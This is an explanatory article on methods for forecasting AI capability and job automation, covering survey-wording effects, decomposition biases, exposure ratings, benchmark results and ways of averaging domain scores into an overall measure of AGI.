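How an outcome is divided can change the forecast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

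The survey's date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than its date for machines doing every occupation. The two dates should nearly agree, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or can itself be thought of as one large task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for tasks should be later, because some tasks are nobody's job.

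The gap also appears in the raw responses published in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it doesn't come from the way the team fitted curves to the answers. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Differences between the people in each group are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the team assigned questions at random, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

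A fourth survey, which the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found the gap again. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey drew on 1,580 researchers and probably underrepresented those at the leading AI companies.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
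| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know the reason. A former employee of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, considered several possible explanations in *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none of them fully satisfactory.

One possible explanation is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expected a disaster might therefore have given a later date for occupations. But they would have to expect a very long interruption, and to have noticed that the occupations question didn't include this assumption.

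Another possible explanation is that people answered the occupations question as if it were about adoption. Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor", the survey's name for the second outcome, sounds like something that happens in workplaces. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, despite that instruction. But if this were the only explanation, researchers would have to expect employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

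The word "task" may also have suggested something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. Or respondents may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. This second explanation is weaker because the survey's example tasks included folding laundry and wiring a house, though each respondent saw only a few examples.

The examples themselves may have affected the forecasts. Respondents asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Those asked about tasks typically saw four from a list of 39. Forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were later than for any of the 39 tasks, so the two groups had very different ideas of what "everything" contains when they reached the final question. This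 seems the most plausible explanation, together with the narrow reading of "task", because both would affect people who skimmed the definitions. The former staff member suggests asking the same people both questions, and checking whether those who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for all tasks.

Adamczewski treated the two questions as different wordings of the same question and merged the answers. Fewer people had answered about occupations, so he resampled their answers until both questions had equal weight. He then drew a curve through each person's three answers and took the median of the curves. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

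His argument for merging is that one number will dominate the coverage anyway. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, six gave only the tasks date, one gave both dates and the other 13 gave neither. He adds that the original analysis had already merged two other versions of the questions, one asking for the probability by a given year and one for the year at a given probability. Answers to these also differ a lot, with the 50% point for the tasks date 34 years away in the first version and 17 in the second.

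A date that merges answers to differently worded questions is a fair summary of what researchers said, but it is less useful as a forecast because nobody has said what event would settle it. A forecaster who has to choose one definition should pick the one that matches the decision the forecast will inform, and publish the answer under the other definition beside it.

Outcomes with similar labels can have slightly different definitions. The survey calls its every-task outcome "high-level machine intelligence". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials but is defined as AI being better than humans at every cognitive task. The respondents also differed, so the restriction to cognitive tasks probably explains only part of the difference between the two forecasts.

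### When dividing helps

The usual argument for decomposition is that people judge small, familiar things better than large, unfamiliar ones. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this in 1994 with quantities that had known answers. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that breaking the problem into factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, showed the same pattern. Decomposition often made the estimates worse when the quantity was neither extreme nor very uncertain.

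The arithmetic of multiplied errors accounts for this. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the forecaster replaces it with three numbers to be multiplied, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\text{typical error of the product} = 2^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.3$$

That is a large improvement on a factor of 10. But if the direct guess was only wrong by a factor of 2, and the three components are each wrong by a factor of 1.6, the product is wrong by a factor of about 2.3, and dividing has made the estimate worse. Even in the favourable case, most of the benefit disappears if the errors all run in the same direction, because three factors of 2 multiply to 8.

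Errors usually do less harm when estimates are added than when they are multiplied, because independent overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in a sum. The evidence therefore favours dividing a count or a weighted share more than dividing an event into a long chain of conditions. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from estimates of quantities that someone could look up rather than probabilities for events that haven't happened.

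Probabilities have a problem of their own, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described in their 1994 paper *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge a description of an event, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If $s(A)$ is the strength of the evidence, or support, that a person finds for $A$, then the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

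$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

When $A$ is made up of two exclusive possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the theory says that

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

When people judge the probability of each part of an outcome separately, their answers usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole, although logically the two should be equal. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A finer list of causes raised the total to 127%. The true figure was over 90%, so the three-way split made the estimate more accurate, but the finer list gave an impossible total.

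An AI forecaster can make the same mistake by listing routes to an outcome. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that any system passes the bookkeeping test by 2028. Asked which company's system will be the first to pass by then, the same person might say 25% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI, 15% for Google and 10% for all others. These add up to 75%, but they should add up to 50% because only one company can be first. This kind of inconsistency is harder to notice among domains, since several can pass and their probabilities may properly add up to more than 100%.

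Detail can also lower the judged chance of an outcome when it describes how the outcome could fail to happen. Asking researchers to name one of the last occupations that will be automated gives them a concrete reason why full automation might not have arrived by a given date. On this theory, a list of hard jobs lowers the judged chance that every occupation will be automated, as happened in the survey, though the survey was not designed to test the theory.

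The effect makes an "everything else" domain risky too. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed several of the main reasons from lists of why a car won't start. People raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. The "everything else" domain therefore needs a few written examples of what it contains.

### Asking for the total directly

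A forecaster can avoid these problems by not dividing the outcome at all. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP did this in its first round of questions. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it does years of research in days and weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

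Asking respondents directly which overall scenario they expect is quick, and they can allow for surprises and connections between domains that a list of domains would miss. But each scenario still covers several domains, and respondents have to weigh them without reporting the weights. Two experts with identical expectations, such as that AI will speed up research enormously but write mediocre novels, could choose different scenarios because they weigh research and fiction differently.

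Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that offering only these three scenarios could anchor respondents' estimates. If even the slow scenario describes substantial progress, respondents may take it as the lowest reasonable expectation. The objection is partly answered by the question's wording, which asks which scenario fits best, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still be scored as slow. But reading the options may still influence people's estimates. Researchers could test for this effect by giving randomly chosen panellists a version with a fourth, slower scenario.

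A second fault, which the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, was that the institute reported expected shares of votes as the probabilities of the scenarios. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23% for rapid. The institute has since corrected its wording.

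Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that 69 economists assigned an average probability of 47% to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress.

### Reconciling the two forecasts

A careful forecaster forecasts the total both directly and by combining forecasts for each domain, then compares the results. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of demand forecasting, attributed differences in accuracy between the two methods to the random errors people make in every judgement and their failure to use demand in one store as evidence about demand in another.

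When forecasts disagree, the first thing to compare is how they define the outcome. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are compatible because a Nobel-level discovery requires exceptional ability in one field, while doing 80% of a worker's job requires AI to handle a large share of ordinary work.

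The forecaster next checks that the numbers are consistent. The chance that every domain passes can't exceed the chance that the hardest one does, which in the five-domain example is 30%, for home electrical repair. A forecaster who feels that all five are 40% likely to pass together must either lower that figure or raise the rating for home electrical repair.

Any disagreement that remains can be averaged away, with more weight on the forecast that tends to be more accurate. Let $B$ be the total built from the domains, $D$ the direct forecast, and $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_D$ their typical errors. If the errors are independent, the best combination is

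$$R = \frac{\sigma_D^2\, B + \sigma_B^2\, D}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

Suppose the domains give 3.2 passes and the direct forecast is 2.4. With equal typical errors, the combined forecast is 2.8. If the direct forecast's typical error is twice as large, it gets a fifth of the weight and the combined forecast is 3.0. When one person makes both forecasts, the errors are probably not independent, so averaging improves accuracy less than the formula implies.

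The domain probabilities then have to change so that they add up to the new total. One way is to apply the same shift to all of them on the logit scale, as Morris did for House seats. To bring the sum down from 3.2 to 2.8, the shift is −0.42:

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Contract drafting | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Video editing | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse packing | 0.50 | 0.40 |
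| Home electrical repair | 0.30 | 0.22 |

If the domains are independent, the chance that all five pass drops from 8% to 3%. A uniform shift makes sense when the direct forecast reflects a general concern, such as slower investment. If the forecaster's concern is specifically about robots, only the ratings for warehouse packing and electrical repair should change.

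## Rating each domain and turning ratings into probabilities

Raters of AI draw on expert opinion, the judgement of language models, records of use, and tests on real work. Cook's raters all predict who will win a given seat in November, but raters of AI answer questions that differ from one another and mostly don't specify a date. A forecaster therefore has to work out what an AI rating means before attaching a probability to it.

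### Asking experts

Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations using expert opinion on 70 of them. With help from AI researchers, they labelled each of the 70 yes or no for whether machines could technically take over the whole job. O*NET scores occupations on nine characteristics that Frey and Osborne considered hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the label from these nine scores, then applied it to all 702 occupations. The resulting probabilities run from 0.003 to 0.99 (Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). About half of US employment was in occupations above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

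A score of 0.9 is closer to a 90% chance that the researchers would have labelled the occupation "yes" if they had considered it than to a 90% chance that the job will disappear. The training data included no occupation that machines had actually taken over, so any mistake in the 70 labels carries through to all 702 scores.

The headline figure also depended on treating each job as a single unit. According to Epoch AI, Arntz and colleagues reworked the same scores in 2016 using survey data on individual workers' tasks, and estimated that 9% of jobs across the OECD countries were at high risk.

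Duckworth and colleagues (2019) asked 156 specialists in machine learning and robotics about tasks instead of jobs. The four-point scale ran from not automatable to completely automatable, so raters could record that a machine could do part of a task. The researchers then used 120 O*NET features to extend the answers to other work, and found few fully automatable occupations. But they had asked about technology that existed at the time, so a low rating did not mean that the rater expected machines to remain unable to do the task.

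Loose wording can make expert ratings almost impossible to interpret. In a 2018 survey of people at three machine learning conferences, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of tasks AI would be able to automate in ten years, without defining "automatable". Epoch AI reports that the answers ranged from 10% to 100%. That range reflects disagreement about both AI and the meaning of the word, and nobody can now separate the two. Scales with a written description of each level, such as the OECD's, leave less room for differing interpretations.

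### Asking language models

O*NET lists about 19,000 tasks, too many for a panel of experts to rate repeatedly. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time each task takes. They put tasks that would require the model to understand images in a separate class. Researchers have reused the GPT-4 ratings since.

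A newer method asks narrower questions. One O*NET task for tax preparers is to prepare, or help prepare, tax returns for individuals and small businesses. That covers several kinds of work, so Dominski and colleagues had a language model split each task into three to six subtasks and estimate each one's share of the time. This turned 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about each subtask:

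- How much of the time could AI save?
- Could AI complete it to a professional standard without a person?
- Does a person keep an advantage, because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement?

The models answered the first two questions twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for costs, regulation and company rules. Dominski and colleagues kept the lower answer. The subtasks in this table follow their example, but the numbers are illustrative.

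| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI saves | AI completes it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 25% | 50% | No | No |
| Compute taxable income | 20% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Enter the data | 20% | 90% | Yes | No |
| Review the return | 15% | 40% | No | Yes |
| Talk to the client | 15% | 20% | No | Yes |
| Authorise the return | 5% | 0% | No | Yes |

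Weighted by time, AI saves 55.5% of the work ($A$), completes 40% alone ($B$), and leaves people with an advantage in 35% ($C$). The exposure score is the average of the three, with the last one reversed so that a higher number always means more exposure:

$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3} = \frac{55.5 + 40 + 65}{3} = 53.5$$

The models repeat the exercise for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out multi-step work. Dominski and colleagues date widespread workplace use of the last three to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026. The average occupation scored 12, 27, 36 and 45 at the four stages. Because the subtasks stay fixed, the scores rise only because the raters believe AI can do more at each stage.

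In the example, AI scores 53.5 but can't finish a tax return without a person, so the score isn't the probability that AI can prepare one. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test with 50 professional tax assignments built from client files, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts when a pass required 95% on the grading criteria. A model with that pass rate might still save a tax preparer half a day.

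The choice of rater can matter more than the choice of occupation. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%, and their rankings of jobs barely correlated.

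The three raters in the tax example also disagreed about the level of exposure, but they ranked tasks in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Fixed subtasks and narrower questions probably explain some of the improvement, although the two studies also used different models. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't compare one rater's score with another's, because the difference may come from the raters rather than the work.

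### Counting actual use

Anthropic's "observed exposure" starts from what people do with Claude. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in a sample of work-related use and the 2023 ratings gave it at least 0.5. Its score is then

$$\text{observed exposure} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{share of use that is delegated}$$

A task scores 0.8 if people hand it over to Claude in 60% of cases and work on it with Claude in the other 40%. Anthropic averages these scores over each occupation's tasks, weighted by time. Steele and Cruz put the mean across occupations at 0.08 and the maximum at 0.73.

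A task counts only if the 2023 ratings classed it as exposed, which is a serious weakness. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a score built partly from theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

A score of zero can also have several causes. In the data behind *Who Counts as Exposed?*, only 7.6% of tasks scored above zero. The rest might be unsuited to AI, or workers might do them too rarely for them to appear in the data. Workers might also be slow to adopt AI, or they might use another company's product.

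For forecasters, usage data still have an advantage over opinions because they record events. A forecaster can check a prediction that contract drafting will account for at least 1% of recorded use by June 2028, as long as the company keeps publishing its figures and counting in the same way.

### Testing AI on real work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People who do these jobs supplied the tasks. Graders compare the AI's finished work, such as a legal brief, with an expert's, and the rating is how often they prefer the AI's.

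By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own version of the test, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess based on head-to-head results. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of

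$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A nine-point Elo lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The top three are nearly tied, and we can't tell from their Elo ratings alone how often any of them would satisfy an employer.

Epoch AI argues that GDPval has failed as an early indicator of automation, since models matched the experts and the economic effects remained muted. It says this is because benchmarks have to be quick to run and grade, which favours clean tasks with a clear end, while real jobs are full of messy ones. The muted effects alone are weak evidence for this argument, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that works. The point about clean tasks is stronger, and other tests support it. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, contrast GDPval, where AI won more than half of the comparisons in some occupations,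 with a 2025 test on complex freelance projects, where agents could complete fewer than 3%. They attribute part of the difference to each team designing its own tasks.

GDPval is also expensive. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that its tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce and cover less than 5% of US occupations. They had language models write work requests instead, for less than $1,000, and used another model to grade the answers. On 43 of the GDPval occupations, scores on these cheaper tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability tests did. The cheaper tests are therefore useful for guessing which model will do better in an occupation GDPval leaves out. They are a poor basis for deciding that a domain has passed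 its threshold, because a rank correlation doesn't show whether the better model is good enough.

### How far the measures agree

Older AI ratings agree little with one another. When Epoch AI compared several of them across occupations, the closest pair of AI-focused measures explained only 8% of each other's variation, a correlation of about 0.28.

Steele and Cruz compared seven measures, including newer ones, and found that they still rank jobs differently. The most exposed occupation is the telemarketer in Frey and Osborne's ratings, the genetic counsellor in a 2021 measure based on human abilities, and the wastewater treatment operator in one that matches job descriptions to AI patents. Measures published since 2021 agree somewhat better. Anthropic's observed exposure and Steele and Cruz's own measure agree most closely, with a correlation of 0.89, but both rely on Claude usage from 2025,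 so they are hardly independent.

Much of the apparent accuracy of exposure ratings may come from easy distinctions, such as the one between roofing and accounting. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tested how often the 2023 ratings ranked a task with recorded use above one without it, counting ties as half. The ratings did so 77% of the time across all tasks, but 54% among tasks they had rated as feasible, where guessing would give 50%. Even the 77% overstates their accuracy, because Anthropic's measure of use can't record any in tasks that the 2023 ratings had rated as infeasible.

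In the five-domain example, exposure ratings would help distinguish contract drafting from home electrical repair, but they would help little in predicting whether contract drafting or bookkeeping will pass first.

### From a label to a probability

A rating of "likely" can be turned into a probability only if it refers to an event with a threshold and a date. Epoch AI offers a good example of a threshold. In February 2026, one of its writers tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI, and he counted a task as done only if the result was good enough for him to use.

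| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are one person's rough guesses, but their meaning is clear and he can score them. He also warned that the three tasks don't represent his whole job, so AI could do all of them without replacing him.

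Some labels also need to specify a place. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate the same tasks separately for 124 economies, based on whether current technology, including AI, could feasibly take over a significant part of the work there. In low-income economies, 43% of all task-and-country pairs were exposed according to the US rating but not the local one, compared with 7% in high-income economies.

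Once the event is defined, the probability for a label should come from how often the event happened in past domains with that label, as it does for rated House seats. Some existing data allow a rough version of this. Wan and colleagues identified 7,159 tasks on which they expect current chatbots to save at least a quarter of the time. Of these, 1,478 (21%) had noticeable Claude use. That figure describes one company's product at one point in time and isn't a forecast, but it is a much better guide to current Claude use than the label's everyday meaning.

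Suppose the forecaster in the opening example has used the same five labels for several years, always about two years before the deadline, and has 120 results. The counts are invented.

| Rating | Original probability | Domains rated | Passed | Share passed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.90 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Very likely | 0.80 | 25 | 22 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.78 |
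| Toss-up | 0.50 | 25 | 16 | 64% | 0.60 |
| Unlikely | 0.30 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.33 |

AI has beaten the original probabilities at every step, most clearly in the toss-ups. But 25 toss-ups are a small sample, and the 64% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The new probability is therefore a compromise between the record and the original figure:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{k + m\,p_{\text{old}}}{n + m}$$

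Here $n$ is the number of domains with that rating, $k$ is the number that passed, and $m$ is the number of results the original probability counts as. With $m = 10$, the toss-up probability becomes $(16 + 5)/(25 + 10) = 0.60$. As results accumulate, the record outweighs the original probability. If most of the 120 results come from one or two years, they partly reflect the same run of good or bad luck, and the forecaster should choose a larger $m$.

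The new probabilities raise the expected number of passes from 3.2 to 3.5. If the domains are independent, the chance that all five pass rises from 8% to 12%. Both increases come from recalibration, without any new information about bookkeeping or electrical repair.

### When there is no track record

Most people rating AI have no such table. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that nobody can yet know whether current exposure estimates are correct, because the evidence to check them against doesn't exist. Forecasters therefore have to make their first estimates without it.

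A forecaster can start with a reference class, a group of similar past cases with known outcomes. For warehouse packing, the forecaster might look at earlier robotics tests that had a similar score two years before the deadline and count how many later passed. Choosing the class is difficult. Suppose 6 of 10 tests in controlled settings passed, but only 3 of 12 other robotics tests did. A warehouse is more orderly than a house and less orderly than a laboratory, so either class is defensible.

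In that case the forecaster should use the whole range, 0.25 to 0.60, when calculating the total. In the original example, the expected number of passes then lies between 2.95 and 3.3, and the chance that all five pass lies between 4% and 9%. Moving from the bottom of the warehouse packing range to the top barely changes the expected number of passes but more than doubles the chance that all five pass, so whether the choice of class deserves another week of research depends on which of these two results the forecaster needs.

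Several raters are better than one, up to a point. If $k$ raters have equally large typical errors, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is $r$, then

$$\frac{\text{typical error of the average}}{\text{typical error of one rater}} = \sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{k}}$$

If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three raters reduces the typical error by 18%, and no number of raters can reduce it by more than 29%. Three language models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes, so adding a working bookkeeper could improve the average more than adding a fourth model would. The raters should write down their answers before discussing them, because otherwise the first person to speak confidently can sway the others.

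Combining different kinds of rating can help for the same reason. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a weighted combination of five exposure measures predicted unemployment risk much better than single scores did.

### Common mistakes

**Reading "possible today" as "will be adopted".** Frey and Osborne labeled jobs by whether automating them was technically possible, but their result became famous as a warning that half of all jobs were at risk. Forecasting adoption requires a second probability, like the 40% in the opening example.

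**Using ratings that have expired.** Lund and colleagues say policy research still relies on the 2023 exposure scores, although they concern the language models of that time. In the staged ratings, the share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% for chatbots to 41% for agents, so a rating of "low exposure" could go out of date even if the work doesn't change. A rating should therefore always include its date and the AI system it refers to. Recalibration tables can also expire, because pass rates from a period of slow progress will be too low for a period of fast progress.

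Rankings of occupations seem to stay accurate longer than the levels of their scores, so an old rating may still help predict which occupation will adopt AI first long after it has stopped helping to predict when. Dominski and colleagues found that one version of the 2023 scores had a correlation of 0.73 with workers' reported use of AI in 2025 and 2026. The correlation was 0.57 for the level of their own newer score and 0.77 for the rise in that score.

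An ordered scale establishes that level 3 is above level 2, but not by how much, so treating its steps as equal is an assumption. In the 2023 ratings, the half point for tasks that need extra software is a convention. *Who Counts as Exposed?* kept the task ratings the same and recalculated how many US workers are in occupations with an average above 0.5. The total is 5.5 million if tasks that need extra software or image understanding count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count for half a point, and 74.1 million if they count for a full point.

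Steele and Cruz made a similar choice when they turned Claude usage into a measure of exposure. They assumed that AI could do 80% of a task in the most-used group, which averaged 1,829 queries per task, and 70% in the next group, which averaged 103. They assigned 50% to a task with about 16 queries and 5% to a task with none. Going from no queries to about 16 therefore raises the assumed share by 45 points, while the 18-fold increase between the top two groups raises it by 10. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they aren't based on any record of what AI completed.

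Even a finely graded scale can mislead if its zero is arbitrary. Lund and colleagues report that leading models have improved by 26% since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the gaps between models the same but make the percentage much smaller. A forecaster can avoid this problem by converting each rating to a probability before doing any arithmetic.

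## Combining domain scores into one measure of capability

Many published measures of AI capability combine test scores instead of probabilities. The total then depends on how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A rule that allows this is called compensatory. Under the minimum rule, which allows no compensation, the total is the lowest score.

### One formula for many averages

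Most of the usual rules are special cases of the weighted power mean. Let $s_i$ be the score in domain $i$, let $w_i$ be its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $p$ be a number that the forecaster chooses:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, $1 / \sum_i (w_i / s_i)$. The formula has no value at $p = 0$ because $1/p$ doesn't exist there, but it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. For small $p$, $s_i^{\,p}$ is close to $1 + p \ln s_i$, so

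$$M_p \approx \left(1 + p \sum_i w_i \ln s_i\right)^{1/p} \longrightarrow \exp\left(\sum_i w_i \ln s_i\right) = \prod_i s_i^{\,w_i}$$

As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the lowest score dominates the sum and the result approaches the minimum.

Suppose ten domains have equal weight. System A scores 60 in all of them, while system B scores 80 in eight and 10 in the other two.

| Rule | $p$ | System A | System B |
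|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 60 | 66 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 60 | 33 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 60 | 10 |

B is ahead only when $p$ is above about 0.45. Changing the weights can also reverse the order. Under the arithmetic mean, A scores higher than B when the two weak domains together have more than 29% of the weight.

The rule for combining scores also determines which improvements count most. A 10-point gain in any one domain raises B's arithmetic mean by 1 point. The same gain raises B's geometric mean by almost 4 points in a weak domain (from 10 to 20), but by only 0.6 points in a strong one (from 80 to 90).

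The choice of average can also change the order of real systems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the scores of several 2025 models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 against 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 against 42.3. The difference in order is due to one test, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both averages.

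### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean of ten domain scores, so each domain counts for 10% of the total. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. The table rescales each domain to run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives alternative weights from Reynolds (2025), *From Checklists to Clusters*.

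| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weight in Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
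| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth. Equal weights also let anyone check the sum and prevent anyone from raising a favoured system's score by adjusting the weights. Each domain is capped at 10 points, even if a system is far better than people at mathematics, for example, so a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain. Every power mean of the domain scores is then 100%, so the choice of mean affects how far from 100% a system appears to be but not when it reaches 100%.

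Reynolds objects that equal weighting is a strong claim about what matters. A zero for memory storage is worse than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn, but one that can't store anything new can't build on experience. Reynolds instead proposes illustrative percentages, based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and recommends publishing the totals from both weightings, along with how much the result changes with the weights.

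However, these weights raise GPT-4's score from 27 to 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to 64. They favour the domains where language models are strong, and they give memory storage only 7%, less than it had before. Changing the weights is a poor way to account for a missing ability anyway, because under an arithmetic mean a zero in one domain lowers the overall score by at most that domain's weight.

Both totals are also out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* website shows profiles for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published scores on this scale for the much stronger models of 2026.

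### When one score is zero

Fourati changes the exponent instead of the weights. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so a system that completely lacks one isn't general, however high its average score. The proposed "coherence" score is the average of $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1.

| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Coherence score |
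|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(The paper has 58 for GPT-5 where the table of domain scores gives 57.)

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1 point out of 100 instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39 and its coherence score about 36. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell one-millionth of the full score from one-hundredth, so the coherence score of 24 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of floor.

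The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30, the arithmetic mean of its domain scores would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would jump to 54. A developer would start with memory to raise the coherence score but could leave it until last to raise the arithmetic mean.

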